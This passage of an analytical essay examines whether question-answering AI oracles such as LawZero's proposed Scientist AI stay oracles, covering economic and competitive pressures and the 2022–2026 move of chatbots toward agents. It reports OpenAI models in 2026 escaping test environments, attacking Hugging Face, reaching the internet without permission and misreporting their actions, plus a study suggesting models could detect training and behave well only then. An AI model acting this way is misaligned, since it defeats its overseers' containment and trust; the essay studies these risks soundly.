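Part of the answer is that a predictor only scores plans, so something else has to propose them. LawZero's overview of the design describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. But the generator does not have to be a powerful agent with its own goals, so the objection still counts against deliberately pairing a trusted predictor with an untrusted agent. The objection is weaker when a company has already built the agent and wants some protection from it.

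The third use is to help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. An untrustworthy agent might propose code with a hidden back door, whereas a predictor without goals would have no reason to. Bengio and colleagues think people may one day need such a superintelligent agent to defend against a hostile one. This use requires the most trust in the predictor, because a mistake here could carry over into a far more powerful system.

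### LawZero's work so far

Bengio founded LawZero on 3 June 2025, according to Wikipedia. In mid-2026 LawZero had about 25 researchers and hoped to have around 70 by the end of the year.

Its main theoretical results are in the July 2026 paper. Besides the bound on dangerous predictors, Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor is consequence-invariant. Both results depend on assumptions about how the system would be built, and parts of the method for building it don't exist yet. For example, the paper lists requirements for the step that turns raw text into records of who claimed what, but gives no finished algorithm. It also suggests tests for a future system, such as checking whether its answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated.

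LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models. In one study on its research page, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out some of the activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use the blanking method during training, so a model that detects it might be able to tell when it is being trained. An oracle that could recognise training might behave well only then. The study did not test whether Scientist AI would avoid this possible hazard.

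Training the full Scientist AI at scale was still a plan in the summer of 2026. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero said would be essential for training and evaluating core components of the system.

The 2025 proposal included a quicker option, adapting an existing language model into a guardrail while work on the full system continued. The 2026 paper rules out building the full system from an existing model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. But it allows that an adapted model could provide evidence about whether the approach makes predictions safer and more accurate. For example, researchers could ask an adapted model and an ordinary one the same questions about events that a forecast might influence, and check whether the adapted model's answers are more accurate.

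## The argument that an oracle's owners would let it act

Even if somebody builds a working predictor with no goals, its owner can use a short program to turn it into an agent. Safe designs guard against a system that schemes, but they do little to stop an owner who wants the system to act.

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that many things would tempt owners to do this, and that oracles were therefore "unlikely to remain as pure oracles for long". Their argument, assembled from several parts of their survey, runs as follows:

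1. An oracle is cheap to turn into an agent.
2. The agent is worth more to its owner than the oracle was.
3. Owners who convert their oracles gain on rivals who don't.
4. No rule or agreement holds all the owners back.
5. So oracles do not stay oracles.

Even an owner with no competitors could be tempted to let an oracle act, because the change would cost little and make the system more valuable. Competition also pushes owners to do this when they would prefer to be careful.

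### The cost of conversion

Sotala and Yampolskiy say that people could turn any oracle into a freely acting system "relatively easily". This is plausible where institutions already accept instructions from computers, as stock exchanges do. A model that advises surgeons is much harder to convert, because the hospital would also need a robot that can perform surgery.

The claim does not hold for every oracle, though. A theorem prover connected to a bank account would do nothing useful with the money, and an oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no" would make a weak agent. The claim applies best to general predictors, which are the oracles people most want.

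An oracle that is easy to convert into an agent may still make a bad one. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99 times in 100, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. If the mistakes are independent and no one checks the steps, the model will finish a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. A person checking each step would catch some of the mistakes. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the model would finish the task about 90 per cent of the time without a checker. Conversion therefore becomes more attractive as models improve, even if it gets no easier.

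An owner might also turn an oracle into an agent without meaning to. The writer Gwern argues this about Google Maps, Karnofsky's usual example of a tool, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He presumes that Google constantly tests variations of Maps on its users and keeps whatever increases usage. If so, the experiments select displays for their effect on people, although the route planner itself only scores routes. Gwern calls the result a "secret agent".

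### What an owner gains by removing the person

Gwern's essay has an economic half and a half about intelligence. The economic half starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a model takes 1 minute to produce an answer and a person takes 9 minutes to check it and carry it out. Suppose also, as in the table, that software could carry out the answer almost instantly.

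| Arrangement | Time per answer | Answers carried out in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with a person | 10 minutes | 48 |
| Model ten times faster, with a person | 9.1 minutes | about 53 |
| Original model, no person | 1 minute | 480 |
| Model ten times faster, no person | 0.1 minutes | 4,800 |

Making the model ten times faster saves 0.9 minutes, while removing the person saves 9. Even an infinitely fast model would raise output by only 11 per cent if the person stayed. Removing the person also becomes more valuable as the model improves. It multiplies output by 10 with the original model and by about 91 with the faster one.

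High-frequency trading is the main commercial example in both works. Gwern points out that if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, no improvement to the software can make the firm more than twice as fast. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that traders with longer horizons also benefit from being faster than their competitors. Because market prices reflect so many kinds of knowledge, a trading program improves with broader knowledge of the world as well as with speed. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect traders to adopt most advances towards general AI quickly, leaving people little opportunity to vet each decision.

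These firms built their software to trade, so they never had an oracle to release. The example is good evidence that buyers want systems that act, but weaker evidence of what the owner of a working oracle would do. It also suggests that some firms would never build an oracle.

Chess shows how a person's checking can lose its value. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs and chose among their suggestions. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A person can be worth including while she corrects more mistakes than she makes, but she can stop being worth including without getting any worse at her job.

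Gwern also thinks advice is usually a substitute for what people want. A driver would rather be at her destination than know the best route to it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, likewise says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

The oracle itself might also advise its owner to let it act. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical owner who asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources she controls. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better than anything else she has, so an honest planner could recommend that she put it to work directly. The tool could recommend this without wanting anything, but only if her question allows such plans. She could rule these out by asking only for plans that people can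 carry out.

### Owners with other motives

Some owners might release an oracle even if nobody would pay for the result. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller's example of a person close to death, or on the losing side of a war, who might free an AI she knew was dangerous. If she cares mainly about her own survival, even a small chance that the AI will save her is better than near-certain death.

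Suppose an oracle's owner cares only about her own survival, expects to die within a month, and thinks that releasing the oracle would give her a 2 per cent chance of living. She would release it even if that also carried a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone else. She would presumably ask it for a cure first, so she would have reason to release it only if its advice were too slow or too hard to follow. Requiring several people to approve a release would help against one dying owner, but less so in a losing war, where everyone with a vote might face the same defeat.

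They also mention designers who would give an advanced AI more freedom for moral or aesthetic reasons. Someone might feel that it was wrong to confine a mind that wanted to get out, but that concern would not apply to an oracle designed as a predictor with no preferences.

### Reasons an agent may be worth less than it seems

Drexler makes the best-developed objection to the claim about value. He argues that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. A collection of more specialised systems could supply all of these services and develop new ones. He thinks a single general agent that modifies itself would be harder and riskier to build, and he sees no compelling practical reason to build one.

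But several of Drexler's services act, such as a system that drives a car, and he explicitly includes agents with stable, bounded tasks. His objection therefore counts against the prediction that owners will build a general agent with open-ended goals, but not against the prediction that they will let their systems act. He also concedes that somebody will probably build such an agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to build artificial general intelligence. And he may underrate one attraction of a general agent, which is that its owner can tell it to make money and then leave it to work, whereas she may still have to direct a collection of services.

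Liability is a more ordinary reason for caution. Gwern accepts that legal regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. Suppose the person in the earlier example costs $60 an hour, so her 9 minutes on each answer cost $9, and she catches one serious mistake in every 1,000 answers. Leaving aside the extra output, removing her saves money if such a mistake costs the owner less than $9,000. A shop that sometimes sends the wrong parcel would remove her, while a hospital that would owe a patient $1 million would keep her. Some rules are also more lenient toward software that only gives advice.

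Liability protects people less as models improve. If she caught only one serious mistake in 100,000 answers, the break-even cost would be $900,000, and the hospital would be close to changing its mind. Liability also can't make an owner pay more than it has. A firm worth $1 billion would lose the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in one a thousand times worse, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest against the disasters people worry about most.

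Many buyers also want to keep control for its own sake. Drexler argues that working out what people want is part of engineering design, so human oversight adds value there. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority over strategy, because a system that could make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options. Amdahl's law supports this expectation, because removing them would save very little time. If a company spends a month deciding where to build a factory, 9 minutes of a director's attention make up about 0.02 per cent of the total.

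The economic case for letting an oracle act is therefore strong for decisions that are fast, frequent and individually minor, but weak for those that are slow, rare and important. Drexler suggests, however, that a hurried leader could scan a menu of options and quickly choose by gut feeling. The system would still be an oracle by the usual definition, but the person would be exercising very little judgment.

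### Whether acting makes a system more capable

In the other half of his essay, Gwern argues that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. If he is right, an owner who wanted only good answers would still have a reason to let the system act.

Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions. He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and looks far enough ahead for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. The proof doesn't show whether the agent would be any better than the tool.

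He thinks so mainly because a system learns faster if it can choose its own data. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it chooses each test, it can try 500 degrees, then 250 or 750, and so on, halving the range each time, so ten tests are enough. If it gets results from random temperatures instead, it will typically need a thousand or more. In simple problems like this, reaching an error of ε takes a number of examples proportional to log(1/ε) with chosen data and to 1/ε with random data.

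Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then played against itself, trying positions that never appeared in the collection, and went from the level of a professional to well beyond any human. A system trained only on expert play can also have strange gaps, because good players avoid the worst moves and so it gets no examples of how to respond to them.

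AlphaGo, however, did its exploring on a simulated board. Many of Gwern's other examples also take place entirely inside a computer, such as a network choosing which part of an image to examine or how long to keep calculating. He uses "agent" more broadly than writers on oracles do. In one of his examples, YouTube had a system that predicted the next video a user would watch, and replaced it with one trained on the longer-term results of its recommendations. The engineer who led the work called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Both systems only recommended videos, so in the terms used for oracles, YouTube changed the measure of success but not the available actions.

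An owner can therefore get much of the benefit without releasing the system. She can let it practise in simulation, or have it choose the ten temperatures while a technician runs the furnace. Using a technician is slower, so the case for release again depends on how much the time is worth. The argument is more persuasive for skills that nobody can simulate well, such as running a company or negotiating a treaty. A system might have to practise these in the world to become good at them, and its advice might be noticeably worse if it never had.

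### Pressure from rivals

The example of the person with a 9-minute task shows why one owner might remove her. Competition can lead owners to do so even when they would all be better off if nobody did. Suppose two trading firms each earn 10 while a person approves every trade. If one firm lets its system act alone, it earns 15 and the other earns 4. If both do, the extra accidents leave each with 8. A firm therefore earns more by letting its system act, whether the other firm keeps human approval (15 instead of 10) or drops it (8 instead of 4). Both firms drop it and earn 8 each, although they could have earned 10.

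If accidents were expensive enough to cut the first firm's payoff from 15 to 9, neither firm would want to convert first. Whether rivalry forces conversion therefore depends on how much of the damage falls on the firm that causes it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy find the same pressure in weapons. They report that the US military wanted to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person orders each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and intervenes if something goes wrong. In some systems that shoot down incoming rockets, operators already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy call these systems automatic because they follow a programmed sequence, so the example shows how speed reduces oversight but is little evidence about general AI. They expect autonomous systems to become increasingly dominant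 in any broad field with high stakes, opponents and a need for quick action, and suggest fraud detection and corporate management as other candidates.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 article also describes the pressure to be first. An owner who thinks that the first powerful AI will bring a decisive advantage has a reason to hurry and skimp on precautions even before any rival acts. In the trading example, each firm could wait and see, earning only 4 for a while. If the first to convert wins everything, waiting is ruinous, and even a false rumour about a rival could set off a release.

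Drexler accepts that competition favours direct control by AI in tactical matters such as trading and missile defence. He denies that this extends to strategy, where quality matters more than speed. He adds that people can approve a strategy in advance that allows for very fast responses, as in US nuclear planning. His distinction between tactics and strategy is useful, but when software carries out a fast response under a plan approved a year earlier, nobody has reviewed that particular action. People still control the strategy, but the software is no longer an oracle because it acts instead of only answering questions.

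### Rules, agreements and a powerful first owner

Sotala and Yampolskiy are pessimistic that rivals could agree to give up dangerous AI research altogether. They know of no technology as broadly useful as advanced AI would be that people have given up for good. Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s but was using them again by the Second World War. Western countries abandoned the pesticide DDT, but they had reasonable alternatives. James Hughes, whom they cite, argues that a ban in one country would move the work to another.

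These examples concern bans on a whole technology. A rule against release would restrict owners much less, because they could keep their oracles and sell the answers. Hughes thinks biological weapons are a bad precedent for giving up AI, since no country has stopped peaceful work such as developing vaccines. But that may make them a good precedent for a rule against release, because countries gave up one use of biology and kept the research. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves count regulation among the most promising proposals for the medium term, so they can't regard every rule as hopeless.

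Enforcement would still be hard. Even if an inspector found that a model only answered questions, its owner could add the connecting software after the inspection. Controlling the hardware would be easier. According to one proposal in the survey, advanced chips come from a few expensive factories, which regulators could find and supervise. This could limit how many organisations could build a powerful oracle, and an agreement among fewer owners is easier to monitor.

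Karnofsky hoped that an agreement would be unnecessary. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he suggested that the first team to create a tool-like oracle might use it to become powerful enough to prevent others from creating dangerous AI. Rivals would then have no chance to gain by turning their oracles into agents. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite one of his forum posts and Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a published phone conversation.

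The plan needs a large lead, and Drexler doubts that anyone will have one. He expects AI research to stay spread across many groups, so that the world's total capability greatly exceeds that of any single system. He allows that progress could speed up so much that one group with its own private tools pulls far ahead. Even then, an oracle could only tell its owners how to stop their rivals. People would have to carry out its advice quickly and against opposition, which is when they would be most tempted to let the system act. Everybody else would also have to trust a group that had made itself strong enough to shut down its competitors.

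A more modest version of the hope looks better. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* suggests that a tool could help people work out how to make advanced AI safe, perhaps so well that it would make earlier work on the problem irrelevant. Owners might still release their systems eventually, but by then they might know how to do it safely. The systems would only have to stay oracles until then. Sotala and Yampolskiy also call oracles a useful stepping stone towards safe agents.

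### Ten owners

How long they stay that way depends partly on how many people own one. Suppose that ten owners each have a 5 per cent chance of converting in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one converts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Over five years, the chance that at least one owner converts its oracle rises to 92 per cent. Each owner could truthfully say that it was unlikely to convert its oracle this year, yet at least one would almost certainly do so within a decade. The oracles could also persuade people to release them, which would add to the risk from the owners' own motives.

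The 5 per cent is invented, and independence is a doubtful assumption because owners share laws, insurers, customers and news. Suppose that in nine years out of ten a law or a recent scandal keeps everyone from converting, and that in the tenth year each owner has a 50 per cent chance of converting. Each owner's chance still averages 5 per cent a year, but the average chance that at least one converts falls from 40 per cent to about 10. In the tenth year, though, about five of the ten would convert together.

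Rivalry makes the owners' decisions depend on one another in a different way. It may have little effect on the chance of the first conversion, but it makes later ones more likely. If one conversion raised each of the other nine owners' yearly chance of converting from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one of them followed within a year would be 87 per cent.

The conclusion that oracles "do not stay oracles" could mean that at least one owner will let its oracle act, or that nearly all owners will. The calculation for ten independent owners supports only the first reading, which is enough if a single released system could do irreparable harm. If the danger comes instead from whole industries running without human checks, it depends on how many owners follow the first. A well-publicised accident at the first firm to let its oracle act might persuade the other nine to keep their human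 checks.

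## How question-answering models were given tools, 2022 to 2026

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could only reply to the people who wrote to it, which made it an oracle by the usual definition. Less than four months later, OpenAI began connecting it to other software. By November 2026, it was advertising its newest models for work they could do on a computer by themselves.

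This history is probably the best test so far of the argument that owners will let their oracles act, though an imperfect one. ChatGPT was not superintelligent and made frequent mistakes. Nobody had confined it, and it ran on many machines and served the public. OpenAI had to decide whether to make a popular product more useful, not whether to free a machine it thought dangerous.

### From plugins to ChatGPT agent

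In December 2021, before ChatGPT, OpenAI's WebGPT project trained a language model to search the web with a simple text browser so that it could answer questions more accurately and cite supporting pages. The aim was to improve answers, not to automate a job, so the project illustrates Gwern's point that an owner who only wants good answers still has a reason to let a system act.

Plugins for ChatGPT followed on 23 March 2023. They let the chatbot look up current information, do calculations and use other companies' services, and OpenAI said users had been asking for them since ChatGPT launched. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, which is roughly the limit Karnofsky had in mind for a tool. But the plugin release also included one from Zapier, a company that links thousands of programs, including email, so the chatbot as a whole was not held to that limit.

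A week later somebody outside the company went much further. Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, published Auto-GPT, a free program that he described as an experiment in making OpenAI's GPT-4 model fully autonomous. GPT-4 itself was 16 days old. Auto-GPT worked in a loop:

1. The user wrote down a few goals.
2. The program sent GPT-4 the goals and a list of available commands, and asked for the next command.
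3. The program ran that command, which might search the web, save a file or execute code.
4. It added the result to its next request and went back to the second step.

A speculator could convert a perfect predictor in much the same way. By default, Auto-GPT waited for the user to approve each command, but she could turn off this step with a single setting, called "continuous" mode.

Auto-GPT became very popular within weeks, but it often repeated the same steps and ran up charges without finishing its task. One would expect this of a model that makes a few mistakes in every hundred steps and seldom notices them.

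In June 2023 OpenAI trained its models to write requests in a form that a customer's software could execute. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could view screenshots, move the cursor, click and type. It completed 14.9 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work. Google demonstrated an agent that could browse the web that December, and OpenAI released one, called Operator, in January 2025.

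Anthropic's main reason for adding computer use was that so much modern work happens on computers. It also argued that it was safer to meet the problems of computer use while its models were still fairly weak than to add the ability later to a more dangerous model. Sotala and Yampolskiy's list of motives for release does not include this safety argument. The argument is respectable, but it would justify giving tools to almost any model that was not yet dangerous.

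Coding agents, which edit and run programs, came next. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released an agent called Codex in May. Programming offered the strongest commercial case for agents because mistakes are easier to catch there than in other work. A computer can test the result, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change.

By April 2025, models were using tools as they reasoned. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini AI models that think with images* describes two models released that month that could search the web, run code and analyse files during a single task. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent combined Operator with a research system, because each lacked abilities that the other had and users wanted. It asked the user before doing anything with serious consequences, such as buying something.

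| Date | Step | Who added the power to act | Time since ChatGPT | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Plugins | OpenAI and partner companies | Under 4 months | Users had asked for them |
| March 2023 | Auto-GPT | An independent developer | 4 months | An experiment in autonomy |
| October 2024 | Claude operates a computer | Anthropic | Almost 2 years | Much work happens on computers |
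| February 2025 | Claude Code | Anthropic | 2 years 3 months | Programmers could delegate tasks |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 2 years 7 months | One system could research and act |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 years 9 months | Faster and more accurate computer use |

OpenAI's September 2026 model, Astra, could work with most ordinary software. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI designed it to use browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so that developers need not build a separate connection for each one. The company's examples in *GPT-6 Astra* include filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. On a newer version of the OSWorld test, Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6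 Sol.

OpenAI also advertises Astra by saying that it can do many tedious tasks faster than the user, which is Gwern's economic argument. People can still ask the same model a question and get an answer, so they can still use an agent as an oracle.

### What agents earn

The argument for release holds only if agents are worth more to their owners than oracles are. Revenue is the obvious measure, but companies rarely report revenue from agents separately.

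Anthropic's accounts come closest to showing how much agents added to revenue. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, and credits the company's early focus on coding for its rise. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year before. But revenue grew ninefold in 2024, before Claude Code appeared, compared with twelvefold in 2025, the year Anthropic introduced it. Better models and more customers would have produced a good deal of growth without any agents.

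When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it said its agent Claude Code was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion, about 18 per cent of the company's total of about $14 billion. The share from all agents was presumably higher, because many customers build their own agents on Claude.

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use. This figure does not show how much revenue came from agents, because it covers both an agent that repairs software all night and a bank that has Claude summarise letters.

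Charging by use gives a developer a reason to prefer agents. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, costs $40 per million output tokens (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word. At that price, OpenAI earns 2 cents from a 500-token answer and $20 from an agent that produces 500,000 tokens during a long task. OpenAI is paid whether or not the customer gains anything from the work.

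It is less clear whether customers gain. In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent.

The second figure counts how many companies see an effect, so it would not change if those that already benefit began to benefit twice as much. Agents may also be useful without yet raising profits, since companies may need time to reorganise, or competition may pass the savings on to customers. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents are useless, but the claim that they already make most large companies more profitable needs better evidence.

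The customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). They evidently expect something in return, though they may be wrong about when they will get it.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice took tools away from some of its own models. In July, models it was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from working on any research task in which they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. This moved OpenAI partway back from agents towards oracles, though only briefly and only in its research.

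It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other tasks one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. The company said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring the models took about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

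After another research model reached the internet without permission on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. In late September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October. The company told reporters that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

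That decision also casts some doubt on an earlier test. OpenAI reported when it launched GPT-6 Astra in early September that the model never went beyond its authorised target in an evaluation modelled on the July attack, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48 per cent of the time. The next version of Astra then failed to meet the company's standard for much the same behaviour. Either the new version was worse in this respect, or the evaluation had missed something that other tests found.

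The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of agents attack its own systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. It also barred the models in training from the internet.

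OpenAI had decided to keep training agents, but in a more secure environment. A model that runs code on a sealed computer can still act, so it isn't an oracle, but it is much more confined than one that can browse the web.

The new box may not be secure. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had since fixed those affecting the safeguards it was using, but that neither group had verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

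On 17 November, less than two months after it held back GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the larger model, Astra, as suited to the hardest projects and lists computer use among its improvements. Customers could use Astra through ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, which lets their own programs use the model.

So OpenAI did move away from release, and accepted real disadvantages to do so, but only briefly. Part of the reason may be that it needs agents for its own defence. It used them to find security flaws in its systems, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. OpenAI therefore cannot keep tools away from its best models for long without giving up what it regards as its best protection.

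### Systems that still only advise

Some valuable models did not become agents. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind introduced in its modern form in 2020, still only predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into regular service in February 2025, and that model still only produces forecasts.

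Both systems had obvious commercial value, so developers probably left them unable to act because there was little to gain by changing that. Suppose a biologist spends an hour using a prediction to decide which protein to test, and the experiment takes four weeks. Removing her would shorten the work by about 0.15 per cent. Under Amdahl's law, the time saved by removing a step is limited to that step's share of the total, and a person's share is much smaller in a slow laboratory than in a nine-minute office task.

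These models are also narrow. A chatbot can write an email, a purchase order or a computer program, which only has to be sent or run to have an effect. AlphaFold produces coordinates describing a molecule's shape, which a bank or web server would not accept as an instruction. To make AlphaFold act, its owner would have to build a second system that decided what to do with the shape. Alphabet, Google's parent company, instead founded a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, where people and other software use such predictions. This gives Alphabet a way to profit from AlphaFold while the model still only answers questions.

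Someone can always connect a system that only answers questions to one that acts on the answers. At the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam, in service since 1997, a computer can close the two gates when the forecast water level is high enough. The barrier was automated years before modern AI because a missed closure could flood a city. In most places, a forecast goes to people who decide whether to cancel a ferry or move their cattle. Whether a forecast triggers a machine or goes to people depends little on how capable the forecasting model is.

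This could change as the work around the models speeds up. If robots cut the biologist's experiment from four weeks to four hours, her hour of thought would be a fifth of the total time, and the case for removing her would be much stronger. A general agent can also call a protein model such as AlphaFold as one of its tools, and then no person would judge the model's predictions before the agent used them.

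### Trading and weapons since 2015

Trading and weapons were the main examples in Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 argument. Both have become steadily more automated, though not quite in the way the two expected.

Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that rapid automated trading had contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. European Union rules in force since January 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to test their software and to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. People choose the limits, and other software enforces them. Sotala and Yampolskiy were right on the narrow point that regulators would not go back to having a person approve each trade.

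Their forecast that traders would quickly adopt most advances towards general AI has been less accurate. Large language models are poorly suited to high-frequency trading because they usually need seconds to compose a reply, while the fastest trading programs react in millionths of a second. These trades are too fast for the most general AI, just as they became too fast for people. Banks do buy large language models, but often for slower work. OpenAI, for example, offers GPT-6.2 for building financial models, which an analyst can read before anyone trades on them.

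Militaries have continued to shift from ordering each attack to supervising the machine. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires that people be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every target. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can fly the last stretch to a target by themselves once an operator has picked it, usually because jamming cuts the radio link. Sotala and Yampolskiy stressed the need to act fast, but an operator who has lost contact can't approve an attack even when there is time.

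United Nations talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and had produced no binding treaty by the end of 2025. This supports the survey's pessimism about agreements between rivals, at least where each side thinks the weapon may help it win.

### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that an oracle is cheap to turn into an agent proved true in a weak sense when one developer did it in the month GPT-4 came out. But OpenAI and Anthropic needed years of training and a great deal of money to make an agent that people would trust with their work. A company that buys a model in 2026 gets most of that training included in the price, so a trusted agent now costs it little more to build than a basic one. Any developer who now wanted to sell a pure oracle would probably have to remove abilities that the model already had.

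There is good evidence that agents are worth more to sellers, and weaker evidence that they are worth more to buyers. Sellers decide what the model can do, so the evidence about sellers may be almost enough to support the argument. But if buyers paid for agents for years without earning more, some would stop, and sellers would have less incentive to offer them.

The effect of rivals is harder to isolate. Competition could explain why Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all presented computer-using agents within about three months, but so could the same requests from customers and the same level of technical progress. What companies tell investors is better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes Anthropic to be saying in its share filing that it will not slow down unilaterally, and that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI. Such a filing both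 promotes the company and lists what could go wrong, so it may exaggerate the company's prospects as well as its risks. Still, an owner that believes it must keep up will behave much as the argument predicts, even if the belief is mistaken.

The premise that no rule holds owners back needs the most qualification. No law required chatbots to remain chatbots, but owners did hold themselves back. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop the development of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and in 2026 it did so more than once. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* reproduces a post from August in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. Owners can evidently pause for a few weeks without an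 agreement. None has tried to pause for years while its competitors went on selling agents, so it is unknown whether one could.

The conclusion that oracles do not stay oracles holds for the leading general chatbots but not for the protein and weather models. The difference seems to depend on whether a system's answers are already close to actions, and whether a person's time is a large part of what it takes to use them.

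The case of a confined superintelligent oracle remains untested. Its owner would have more to fear from a mistake than OpenAI had in March 2023, and far more to gain from letting the system act. But the history of chatbots suggests that an owner may never face that decision as the argument describes it. Developers added tools while their models were still weak, for modest and mostly sensible reasons, and then trained stronger models to use those tools from the start. If the same companies build a superintelligent system in the same way, it will have been an agent for some time before anyone asks whether to release it.

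## How an adviser becomes an authority

An oracle that isn't connected to other software can still end up running a hospital or a ministry if the people who read its answers always follow them. Sotala and Yampolskiy treat this as a separate danger from the oracle's release. A person who decides whether to act on the answers is a safeguard only if she sometimes refuses, and they give several reasons to expect that she will eventually stop refusing.

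### Advice and authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. He and his critics mostly have governments in mind, but their distinctions help separate taking advice from obeying.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that most political philosophers distinguish de facto authority from legitimate authority. A state has de facto authority if people generally obey it because many of them, or at least its officials, think it has a right to their obedience. It has legitimate authority if it has that right.

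Few people would think an oracle had a right to rule them, so an oracle can have "de facto authority" only in the looser sense that people follow its advice as if it were binding, though nobody has given it that power. They might do so out of trust, haste or fear of blame. Someone who obeys out of fear of blame may keep obeying after she stops trusting the oracle.

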